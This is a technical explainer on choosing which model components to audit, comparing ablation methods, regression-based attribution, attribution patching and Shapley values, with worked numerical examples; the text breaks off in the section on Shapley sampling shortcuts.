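# Choosing which model components to audit: additive attribution versus exhaustive ablation

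## What is measured when a component is ablated?

Component attribution scores the internal parts of a machine-learning model by how much each one contributes to something the model does. It is related to two better-known methods: feature attribution, which scores the parts of an input, such as the words of a prompt, and data attribution, which scores the examples a model learned from. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the three share most of their techniques. The most direct technique is ablation, which overrides one or more parts while the rest of the model runs and records how the output changes.

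Auditors need component scores because models have far more parts than anyone can inspect. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, has 1,024 attention heads. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) divides one image classifier into 82,944 parts. An auditor with a behaviour to explain and a few weeks of expert time might look closely at ten or twenty, and so needs a way to rank them first. Additive attribution ablates random groups of components and uses regression to fit one score to each component. Exhaustive methods work systematically through components or combinations of them. The Shapley value, for instance, averages a component's effect over all combinations of the others. Both approaches calculate scores from the outputs of partly ablated models, so any problem with those outputs affects the scores too.

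### Components and masks

A component is any part of a model that one can switch off separately. In language models, the usual choice is the attention head. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads from this stream and adds something back. An attention layer contains many heads working in parallel, each of which carries information from other positions in the text to the current one. The layer adds the sum of its heads' outputs to the stream, so one can remove a single head's output without affecting anything else until the next layer reads the altered stream.

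In image classifiers, the usual component is the convolution filter, a small grid of weights that responds to a visual pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the model. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 144 attention heads, but Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 weight vectors.

A mask records the state of the components in one run. It is a list of $N$ zeros and ones, one per component, with 0 for ablated and 1 for intact. Write $[N]$ for the set of all $N$ components, $S$ for the intact ones, and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the components in $S$ are intact. Then $v([N])$ is the output of the untouched model, and the effect of ablating component $i$ alone is

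$$v([N]) - v([N]\setminus\{i\}).$$

A positive value means that the component supports the measured behaviour. A negative value means that it suppresses the behaviour, so an auditor looking for such components should start at the negative end of the ranking. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite mask convention, with 1 for an ablated head, which flips the sign of every score.

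*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studied the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B three layers at a time, so $N = 3 \times 32 = 96$. In that experiment, $v(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of the model when all 96 heads are ablated but the other 928 heads and all the non-head components still run.

### The output decides the question

The auditor must choose which number to use as $v(S)$. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit difference averaged 3.56, the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's average probability was 49%. These three measures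 respond differently to ablation. For example, ablating a component can halve the logit difference on every sentence, which is a large effect, without changing the number of correct answers, because the right name can still score higher.

Shah and colleagues use a similar quantity for classifiers, the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. They compute it separately for each image, so their scores explain single predictions. Bair and colleagues use accuracy on a set of 100 problems. This suits an auditor who cares about a capability in general, but accuracy on 100 problems changes in steps of one percentage point, so small contributions can go undetected. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reports that accuracy, loss and perplexity (how improbable the text is under the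 model) can rank the same heads in contradictory orders.

Accuracy also does not distinguish between ways of failing. Bair and colleagues found that ablating one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered average accuracy by 81 points on two mathematics benchmarks, 63 points on programming and 38 points on general benchmarks. The ablated model kept repeating one sentence of its own reasoning, and on one set of programming problems it printed only punctuation marks. The head looks like the most important one for mathematics if only mathematics is measured. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and filter them out of their rankings. Whether to exclude them depends on the purpose of the audit. Anyone looking for the mechanism of arithmetic learns little from a head that every task needs, and mathematics accuracy alone cannot distinguish it from a head specific to mathematics.

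### Zero, mean and scaling ablation

There are several ways to override a component. Zero ablation sets its output or weights to zero. This needs no data or tuning, and both Bair et al. and Shah et al. use it. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Scaling ablation multiplies the output by a factor between 0 and 1; Shah et al. tried 0.5.

Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value. Later parts of the network may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing the head removes that offset along with the information the head carries. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, the inputs used to compute the mean, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. Averaging over the test sentences would have preserved the information that one name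 occurs twice, which the model uses to find the answer, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may imitate some other input or conflict with the outputs of the intact components, so that later layers receive a combination they were not trained to handle. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson use gradient descent to search for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. On the task with the two names, the effect of this optimal ablation for the median component was 11.1% of the zero-ablation effect and 33.0% of the mean-ablation effect. By this accounting, most of the effect that zero ablation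 measured for a typical component was spoofing.

The scores were inflated unevenly, which matters to an auditor because a shortlist depends only on their order. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from a more careful intervention, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with the names changed. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. However, the more careful intervention requires matched pairs of inputs, which are hard to construct for most behaviours an auditor would care about.

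For an image classifier, Shah and colleagues found that scores fitted under half-strength scaling closely resembled those fitted under zero ablation, and predicted the outcomes of zero ablation well. This is some reassurance that the choice of ablation matters little, but halving an output and zeroing it push the network in the same direction, so the two methods could give similar scores that both differ from those under mean ablation.

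All these methods put the model into states that do not occur in ordinary use. Shah and colleagues state that ablation shifts the network's activations in a systematic way rather than removing a component, and that the scores predict the result of that shift. Even values that are normal individually can combine into an abnormal state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose that the normal states of a layer fill a circle of radius $r$. Take the first coordinate from a state at the circle's rightmost point and the second from a state at its top. The combined point lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found such departures in practice with three other kinds of intervention. Some are harmless because the difference does not affect later layers.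 Others activate pathways that are dormant in ordinary use, and the experimenter may then attribute to a component an effect that the intervention caused.

Zero ablation tends to disturb the model more than other kinds of ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their means. This disturbance can also distort a ranking indirectly. Ablating an irrelevant head can disrupt relevant heads in later layers, which gives the irrelevant head a high score and can move a component that matters below the cut-off.

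### Three meanings of "exhaustive"

The compute that different searches need is easiest to compare in evaluations, where one evaluation is one measurement of the output under one mask. Searches called "exhaustive" can need very different numbers of evaluations. Bair and colleagues use the word for procedures that ablate every head individually, while Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, use it for the analysis of combinations, which they call infeasible.

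The exhaustive search with the fewest evaluations ablates each component once in the otherwise intact model, which takes $N$ evaluations plus one for the baseline. Greedy selection starts the same way, but then keeps the component whose ablation does the most damage ablated and tests all the others again in the weakened model, repeating until it has chosen $k$ components. This takes about $N \times k$ evaluations. It can find a component that matters only when another is ablated, but only if the search has already ablated that other component. Testing all subsets takes $2^N$ evaluations and measures the effect of every combination.

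| Search | Evaluations | 96 heads | 1,024 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | $N$ | 96 | 1,024 |
| Greedy selection of five | about $5N$ | 480 | 5,120 |
| All subsets | $2^N$ | about $7.9 \times 10^{28}$ | about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ |

One-at-a-time and greedy searches take a lot of compute but are feasible. If each evaluation means solving 100 mathematics problems, one pass over the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B requires 102,400 solutions, and the greedy search 512,000. Testing all subsets is infeasible even for 96 heads, because it would take about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ years at a million evaluations a second. Limiting the group size still leaves 523,776 pairs among 1,024 heads, and about 9.3 trillion groups of five. Nobody therefore has a full table of $v(S)$ for a model of this size against which to check a ranking that takes less compute. Such a ranking can only be checked against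 one-at-a-time and greedy searches, which are themselves approximations, and estimates from sampled masks.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Once a method has chosen a set of components, there are two natural tests: run the model with only that set intact, or run it with only that set ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives both as fractions of the intact model's performance. In the notation above,

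$$\text{faithfulness}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\varnothing)}{v([N]) - v(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}(S) = \frac{v([N]\setminus S) - v(\varnothing)}{v([N]) - v(\varnothing)}.$$

Faithfulness measures how well the model performs with only the chosen components, and a perfect set scores 1. Completeness measures how well the model performs without them, so a perfect set scores 0. The name is awkward because a high score means the set is incomplete.

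A set of components can be faithful without being complete. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two identical circuits in parallel, each enough to produce the answer. One circuit alone has a faithfulness of 1, but it fails the completeness test, also with a score of 1, because the model works just as well without it. Real models come close to this. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), sets of 20 neurons reproduced at least 95% of the model's original prediction on 14 of 16 prompts, but on five of the 16 the model kept more than a fifth of the original probability without the set.

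The heads that Bair and colleagues found fail in the opposite way. Ablating five of them cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on grade-school math problems by about 41 points and its general performance by one point. Yet in preliminary experiments, a model that kept the task's heads and lost most of the others did quite poorly. This is not a serious problem for a shortlist, because solving a word problem also involves reading it, and an auditor does not need ten heads that could run the model by themselves.

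Completeness is thus the more useful test for an audit, but a set can easily pass it without being specific to the task. Ablating a set that contains one universal head will ruin performance on every task, including the one being audited. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each set with 100 random sets of the same size, which guards against mistaking general fragility for importance. This comparison does not catch the universal head, because ablating a set that contains it would easily do more damage than ablating the random sets. Detecting it requires measuring performance on unrelated tasks as well.

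Wang and colleagues also define a stricter kind of completeness, which requires the chosen set and the whole model to behave alike no matter which members of the set are removed from both. Their set had 26 heads, which gives 67 million possible subsets, so they tested only a sample. Random removals produced little difference between the set and the model, but a greedy search found removals that left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead uses the simpler test of removing the whole set at once.

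### What a shortlist must get right

A shortlist needs to achieve less than a full explanation, because it must contain the components that matter but may also contain others. Leaving out a relevant component is a much worse error than including an irrelevant one. An irrelevant component adds one inspection, which usually exposes the mistake, whereas nobody inspects a missing component and nothing later in the audit is certain to reveal the omission.

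A good faithfulness score does not rule out missing heads. Wang and colleagues compared their set of 26 heads with a smaller set that left out two kinds of head: those that lower the model's preference for the right name, and the backups that take over when the main heads fail (an instance of self-repair). The smaller set scored better on faithfulness despite these omissions, coming within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference, while the set of 26 was off by 0.46.

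Shah and colleagues added a small blue square to one corner of half the airplane pictures in an image classifier's training data. The trained classifier scored 89% on ordinary test images but 37% on images with the square, many of which it labelled as airplanes. Ablating a few filters greatly reduced these errors. An auditor whose shortlist omitted those filters could inspect every component on it, find nothing wrong, and approve the flawed model.

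Comparing the time an inspection takes with the harm a missed component does suggests how long the list should be. If an inspection takes one hour and a miss does as much harm as losing fifty hours, any component with more than a 2% chance of mattering is worth inspecting. These figures are invented, but in general a component is worth inspecting when its chance of mattering exceeds the ratio of inspection time to the harm of a miss, with both measured in hours. Bair and colleagues leave a similar margin by selecting five heads in Llama 3.1 8B to allow for noise in the search, although two account for most of the loss in mathematics accuracy.

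## How does additive attribution from sampled ablations work?

Shah and colleagues introduced additive attribution for model components and called their procedure COAR (component attribution via regression). Bair and colleagues later published a version for attention heads that requires far fewer runs but stronger assumptions about the model.

### The COAR procedure

COAR scores the components for one input at a time, such as a single photograph. The analyst first chooses the ablation fraction $\alpha$. Each run then ablates a random set of exactly $\alpha N$ of the $N$ components, passes the photograph through what remains of the model and records the output. After $m$ runs the data consist of $m$ masks $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$ and $m$ outputs $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(m)}$. A linear regression finds the scores $w_1, \dots, w_N$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the squared error

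$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big(b+\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i^{(t)} - y^{(t)}\Big)^2 .$$

Since $x_i$ is 1 for an intact component and 0 for an ablated one, the predicted output is the constant plus the scores of the intact components. Ablating a group lowers the prediction by the sum of its members' scores.

Shah and colleagues' smallest image classifier had 2,306 filters, and each of 50,000 runs ablated a tenth of them, about 230. One run gives little information about any single filter, because ablating the other 229 also changes the output. But each filter was ablated in about 5,000 runs, each time with a different random group of others, so their effects largely average out.

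This averaging also works without regression. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an estimator called subsampling, which compares the mean output of runs that ablated a component with that of runs that did not. Regression uses the same runs more efficiently because it accounts for which other components each run ablated. Both methods assume that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. Kramár and colleagues prove that subsampling is unbiased if there are no interactions. Under a simple model of interactions, its bias is proportional to the probability of ablating each component, which is a reason to keep $\alpha$ small.

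### A worked fit

Take a model with four components, A to D, and ablate half of them in each run. There are six possible masks. Suppose that they give these outputs:

| Intact | Ablated | Measured output | Fitted output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| A, C | B, D | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| A, D | B, C | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C | A, D | 4.0 | 4 | 0 |
| B, D | A, C | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
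| C, D | A, B | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

With all six masks in the data, one solution to the regression scores each component by taking the sum of the three outputs with it intact, subtracting the sum of the three outputs without it, and dividing by four. For A this gives $(15 - 9)/4 = 1.5$. The scores of B, C and D are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the constant is 4, the average output. The fitted output with A and B intact is $4 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 6$, while the measured output is 6.5. Interactions between components cause these errors. Their squares add up to 1 across the six masks, and no other additive scores give a smaller total.

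### Why the scores have no fixed zero

The scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, with a constant of 1, fit these data exactly as well. Every mask leaves two components intact, so adding 1.5 to every score raises every prediction by 3, and lowering the constant by 3 cancels the change. The same happens in any model if all masks have the same size. Each mask then sums to $(1-\alpha)N$, so for any number $c$

$$\big(b - c(1-\alpha)N\big) + \sum_{i}(w_i + c)\,x_i \;=\; b + \sum_i w_i\,x_i .$$

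The data determine the differences between scores but not their common level. Further runs do not help, because every new mask has the same sum. Four of the infinitely many best fits to the example are:

| Scores of A, B, C, D | Constant | Predicted output of the intact model | Predicted fall in output from ablating D alone (a negative fall is a rise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 4 | 4 | −1.5 |
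| 2.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 2 | 6 | −0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 0.5 |

All four fits rank the components in the same order and predict that ablating A instead of D lowers the output by 3. They differ on whether D suppresses the behaviour, supports it or does nothing. The solver determines which fit the analyst sees. One that minimises the sum of the squared scores returns the first row, and one that also includes the constant in that sum returns the second.

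This problem therefore affects the signs and sizes of individual scores, but not a shortlist drawn from the top of the ranking. In a large model, the uncertainty is small compared with the highest scores. If ablating 1,136 filters lowers the output by 5, the average effect is about 0.004 per filter, and different solvers might disagree by roughly that amount. This would hardly matter for a filter with a score of 0.5, but it could reverse the sign of a score of 0.002. A slightly negative score therefore doesn't prove that a component suppresses the behaviour.

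Shah and colleagues' accuracy test cannot detect a wrong level. It measures the correlation between predicted and actual outputs over new masks, which again all have the same size. Changing the level shifts all of those predictions equally, so the correlation stays the same.

One run of the intact model would determine the level. If its output were 7 in the example, only the third row would fit. But every score would then depend on that one measurement, and on the effects staying additive from a half-ablated model to an intact one. Subtracting the intact model's output from each measurement would not determine the level, because the fitted constant would shift by the same amount. Another solution is to ablate each component independently with probability $\alpha$, as subsampling does, so that the number of ablated components varies. With 1,024 heads and a probability of 2%, most runs would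 ablate between 16 and 25 heads.

### Sparse regression

Ordinary regression needs about as many runs as there are scores to fit. With fewer runs, many different sets of scores fit the data perfectly, so the data don't determine even the ranking. Bair and colleagues avoid this requirement with compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that reconstructs a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero.

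They state two assumptions. The first is sparsity: only a small number $k$ of the $N$ heads contribute much to the task. The second is additivity: the effect of ablating several heads is approximately the sum of their separate effects. They do not claim that all heads combine this way, only that the few important ones approximately do. Their model of the data is $y = \Phi x + \varepsilon$, where $\Phi_{ti}$ is 1 if run $t$ ablated head $i$, $x_i$ is the change in accuracy from ablating that head, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which includes all interactions. They estimate $x$ with the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the scores:

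$$\min_{\beta_0,\,x}\;\frac{1}{2M}\,\big\|y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i}|x_i| .$$

Here $M$ is the number of runs and $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy. Each unit of score adds $\lambda$ to the total, so the Lasso sets a score to exactly zero unless it improves the fit by more than the penalty it adds. The heads with the most negative scores go on the shortlist.

To find the heads that matter for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues ablated 2% of the heads in each of 100 runs. This was about 20 heads per run, so each head was ablated about twice. Suppose one head is vital and was ablated in runs 17 and 63. Accuracy falls in those two runs. Most of the other heads ablated in run 17 were also ablated in another run where accuracy stayed normal, so a large negative score for any of them would worsen the fit for that run. A single non-zero score for the vital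 head explains both low results.

Two runs per head is close to the minimum. With 100 runs, there are 4,950 possible pairs, so if each of the 1,024 heads were assigned a random pair, about one in five would share both of its runs with another head, and no regression could separate the two. The smallest setting that Bair and colleagues suggest trying is 100 runs that each ablate 1% of heads, which covers each head about once. Around ten heads would then have identical records, so the method could detect that one of them matters but couldn't identify which.

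With so few runs, how one draws the masks also matters. If each run ablated every head independently with a probability of 2%, about 13% of the heads, or 136 of them, would never be ablated in 100 runs. Bair and colleagues therefore prefer balanced masks, which ablate every head about equally often. On all four tasks they tested, ablating the heads found with balanced masks did at least as much damage as ablating those found with independent masks, and balanced masks needed no more runs to find them.

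According to compressed sensing theory, finding $k$ important components among $N$ takes on the order of $k\log(N/k)$ measurements. This is about 27 for five important heads among 1,024, and about 49 for five among 82,944 components, so a model with 81 times as many components would need less than twice as many runs. But the formula omits a constant factor and applies only to signals that are sparse and linear. Bair and colleagues say only that it informally motivates their method.

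Treating interactions as noise is the weaker part of that motivation. Random errors differ from run to run, but an interaction recurs whenever the same heads are ablated together, and two runs per head allow little averaging. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which applies the method to language models that pass internal information to each other, reasonably calls the additive model "a ranking heuristic" and does not assume that heads act independently.

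Sparsity can fail too. Bair and colleagues applied their method to WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, no search method they tried found heads whose ablation greatly reduced the score. This exception matters because an audit is likely to look for hazardous knowledge. The Lasso would still rank the heads in such a case, so an auditor needs to ablate the top ones and check that the behaviour changes.

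The penalty $\lambda$ should also suit the scale used for accuracy, because the Lasso moves every score towards zero by about $\lambda/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$ when the masks are nearly uncorrelated. Bair and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which gives a reduction of about 0.5 at an ablation fraction $\alpha$ of 2%. This is sensible for accuracy in percentage points, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it would erase every effect smaller than 51 percentage points. *See What I See, Know What I Think* uses a penalty of 0.0001 and ablates 5% of heads, for a reduction of about 0.002. The penalty also helps when all masks have the same size, because it sets the common level of the scores so that their median is zero, which is correct if most heads have no effect.

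### Is it cheap?

Compared with one-at-a-time ablation, which takes about one evaluation per component, COAR is expensive:

| Method and model | Components | Evaluations | Evaluations per component | One evaluation covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAR, ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 21.7 | one image |
| COAR, ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 4.4 | one image |
| COAR, vision transformer | 82,944 | 200,000 | 2.4 | one image |
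| COAR, GPT-2 | 64,512 | 200,000 | 3.1 | one story |
| COAR, Phi-2 | 55,552 | 100,000 | 1.8 | one question |
| Sparse regression, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 100 to 300 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 100 problems (mathematics) |

The ratio falls in the first three rows because Shah and colleagues chose proportionally fewer runs for the models with more components, not because COAR becomes more efficient in larger models. They also found that they could have used fewer runs throughout. With a tenth of the runs on ResNet-18 and a fifth on ResNet-50, COAR still predicted the outcomes of group ablations better than one-at-a-time scores did. For ResNet-50, that is 20,000 evaluations, slightly fewer than the 22,720 needed for one-at-a-time ablation. At best, then, COAR needs about as many evaluations as one-at-a-time ablation, and it needs far fewer only when compared with testing all combinations. Its advantage over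 one-at-a-time ablation is that its scores also describe how components behave when others are missing.

Other studies use quite different numbers of ablation runs. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) does 10,000 runs per example, ablating 75% of the heads in each, then fits an ordinary regression to 80% of the runs and tests its predictions on the other 20%.

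To produce a ranking, sparse regression with 100 evaluations takes about a tenth of the compute of one-at-a-time ablation and a fiftieth of what the greedy search for five heads takes. Each evaluation means solving 100 problems, as it does in the searches that Bair and colleagues compare with sparse regression.

The figure of 100 excludes the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads ablated, and keeping the combination whose top heads do the most damage. Running all nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, plus nine to test the resulting shortlists, which is more than the 1,024 needed to ablate every head once. Reusing masks from the larger runs in the smaller ones could reduce the total to about 900, if the subsets stayed balanced, but that is still close to 1,024. Additive attribution therefore needs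 far fewer evaluations than exhaustive ablation only if the auditor already knows which settings work, for instance from a similar model. Across six models and four tasks, the best settings always used 100 or 200 masks, but the best ablation fraction varied between 1% and 5%.

### Gradient estimates

Gradients offer a way to avoid most ablations altogether. In activation patching, one replaces a component's activation $a$ with the activation $a'$ that it has on a contrasting prompt, and measures the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates the same change from the slope of the output at $a$:

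$$v(a') - v(a) \;\approx\; (a' - a)\cdot\nabla_a v .$$

One backward pass gives the slopes for all components, so ranking them takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues point out that the large language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. Patching each one separately would take 2.7 billion forward passes.

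The estimate is wrong where the output does not change linearly. Kramár and colleagues identify two ways this hides important components, saturation and cancellation. For saturation, suppose a head gives one word an attention weight of 0.993, which falls to 0.007 on the contrasting prompt. The attention curve is almost flat at the starting point, so extrapolating from the slope gives a fall of only 0.07 instead of 0.99. Cancellation occurs when a component's effects offset each other. If it raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1, but an 11% error in estimating the effect through later layers can reduce the total estimate to zero.

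The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the network. To disrupt cancellations, it repeats the backward pass, removing one layer's contribution each time, and averages the absolute estimates. The first correction takes less compute than two forward passes, and the second takes one backward pass per layer. The auditor then patches the top-ranked components individually to remove false positives.

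In tests on models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative, including subsampling from random masks. However, Kramár and colleagues defined importance as the effect of patching a component alone, which is what the gradient approximates. Shah and colleagues tested how well scores predict the effect of ablating groups of components, and COAR did better than a gradient estimate. The gradient is computed on the intact model, so it gives a low score to a component that matters only after another has been ablated.

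The gradient can be far off even as an estimate of single effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured its error on the five components with the largest effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the error ranged from 7% to 69% and was largest for factual recall. In GPT-2, one head ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, so a shortlist of twenty would have missed it. Zhang and Wang correct the estimate with second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. This moved the head to 12th. For Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version reduced the error from 20% to 4% on the task with two names, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall.

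*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches a small sample of components exactly and shifts all the other estimates by the median error in the sample. On a model with 9 billion parameters, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same compute on checking the largest estimates. The correction helps less with choosing a shortlist, because adding the same number to every unmeasured component's estimate doesn't change how those components rank against each other.

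Attribution patching also needs a contrasting prompt. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tracing the target word's score backwards through a linear approximation of each layer, again with one forward and one backward pass. All these methods require an output that varies smoothly with the activations, such as a logit difference. The share of correct answers on 100 mathematics problems has no useful gradient, so an auditor ranking components by accuracy must either choose a smooth substitute or ablate.

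## What does Shapley attribution compute, and what does it cost?

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint reward among the players in a cooperative game. Here the players are model components and the reward is the output $v$. A component's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching it on, taken over all the orders in which the components of a fully ablated model can be switched on one at a time.

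### The formula and a worked example

For a model with $N$ components, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{s}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=s,\; i\notin S}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The difference in square brackets is the marginal effect of component $i$, the change in output from switching it on when only the components in $S$ are intact. The binomial coefficient counts the sets $S$ of size $s$. The formula therefore averages the marginal effect over all sets of each size, then averages these $N$ averages with equal weight. The sizes get equal weight because a component is equally likely to be in any position in a random order.

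Take a model with three components. A and B are duplicates: either one raises the output from 0 to 6, and having both adds nothing more. C has no effect alone but adds 3 when A or B is intact, so the intact model's output is 9. There are six orders, with these marginal effects:

| Order of switching on | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
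| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

One-at-a-time ablation gives a different ranking. Ablating either A or B alone leaves the output at 9, so both score 0, while C scores 3. An auditor using those scores would inspect C and ignore A and B, which together produce most of the output.

A node's effect can vary just as widely in a trained network. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024), in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, illustrate the calculation with a layer of three nodes that together raise accuracy from 10% to 90%. One node adds between 5 and 45 percentage points, depending on which other nodes are present, and its Shapley value is the average, 25 points.

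### The four axioms

The Shapley value is the only way of scoring components that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v([N]) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole difference between the intact model and the fully ablated one.
- Symmetry: two components that have the same effect on every set of others get the same score.
- Null player: a component that never changes the output scores zero.
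- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two measurements, each component's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

The proof is short, and it also explains how the Shapley value treats interactions. For any group of components $R$, imagine an output that is 1 if every member of $R$ is intact and 0 otherwise. Components outside $R$ never matter, so they score zero. The members are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1, so each scores $1/|R|$. Every possible $v$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of such outputs, with some weight $c_R$ for each group, and additivity then leaves only one possible score:

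$$\phi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{c_R}{|R|} .$$

Each group's weight is divided equally among its members. In the example, the weights are 6 for A alone, 6 for B alone, −6 for A and B together (since the pair gives 6, not 12), 3 for A with C, 3 for B with C, and −3 for all three. A's shares add up to a score of $6 - 3 + 1.5 - 1 = 3.5$, as before.

Efficiency appeals to an auditor because the scores account for the whole effect. The Shapley values in the example add up to 9, whereas the one-at-a-time scores add up to 3 and miss two-thirds of the effect. Symmetry and efficiency together ensure that duplicates share the credit for their effect, so neither drops to zero merely because the other exists. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) suggest that, because of additivity, hospitals unable to share their test data could each score the components of a common model and then combine the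 scores.

Sharing credit means that a component's score can differ from the effect of ablating it. A scores 3.5, but ablating A alone does nothing. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes this point about whole models, where two identical models each receive a Shapley value of 1/2 although either could replace the other. A positive score alone therefore doesn't show that a component is necessary or whether it has a duplicate. Sharing credit also lowers each duplicate's score. If ten identical heads jointly contribute 6, each scores 0.6 and ranks below a single head that contributes 1, so a short list could leave out all ten.

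### Averaging over broken models

The axioms determine how to divide the difference between $v([N])$ and $v(\varnothing)$, but not whether the partially ablated models are worth averaging over. Since every size of $S$ has equal weight, half of the weight in the average goes to models with more than half of their components ablated. These models may have little in common with the one an auditor is examining.

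Ghorbani and Zou found that randomly ablating about 10% of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3, an image classifier, was enough to destroy its accuracy. Roughly 90% of the weight in a filter's Shapley value therefore falls on models that no longer work.

How much harm this does depends on the output. When the output is accuracy, switching on one more filter in a broken classifier usually changes nothing, so those terms are close to zero and shrink all the scores without greatly changing their order. Unlike accuracy, a logit difference has no floor. It can rise and fall in a broken model for reasons unrelated to the deployed one, and the Shapley value includes those changes in full.

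### Sampling random orders

An exact calculation requires the output under all $2^N$ masks, so researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of orders. They draw a random order, start with the intact model and ablate the components one after another, measuring the output at each step. Each drop in output is one sample of the marginal effect of the component just ablated. A complete order takes $N$ evaluations, plus one for the intact model, and gives one sample per component. Averaging a component's samples over many orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

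*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which applies the method to passages in a language model's prompt, gives an error bound that holds equally for components. If no component ever changes the output by more than $B$, then after $M$ orders all $N$ estimates are within

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{M}}$$

of the true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose an auditor wants the scores of 1,024 heads to within five percentage points of accuracy, with 95% confidence. The bound asks for about 8,500 orders, or 8.7 million evaluations. Accuracy to within one point takes 25 times as many. These are worst-case figures, because most components' effects vary much less than the bound allows, but they explain why nobody runs the plain method on a large model without shortcuts or a tolerance for noise.

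### Truncation and bandit stopping

Ghorbani and Zou introduced two shortcuts that made the calculation feasible for Inception-v3. One, truncation, works because a heavily ablated network is already useless. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm records an effect of zero for every remaining filter in that order and starts a new order. For Inception-v3, this avoids more than 90% of the evaluations.

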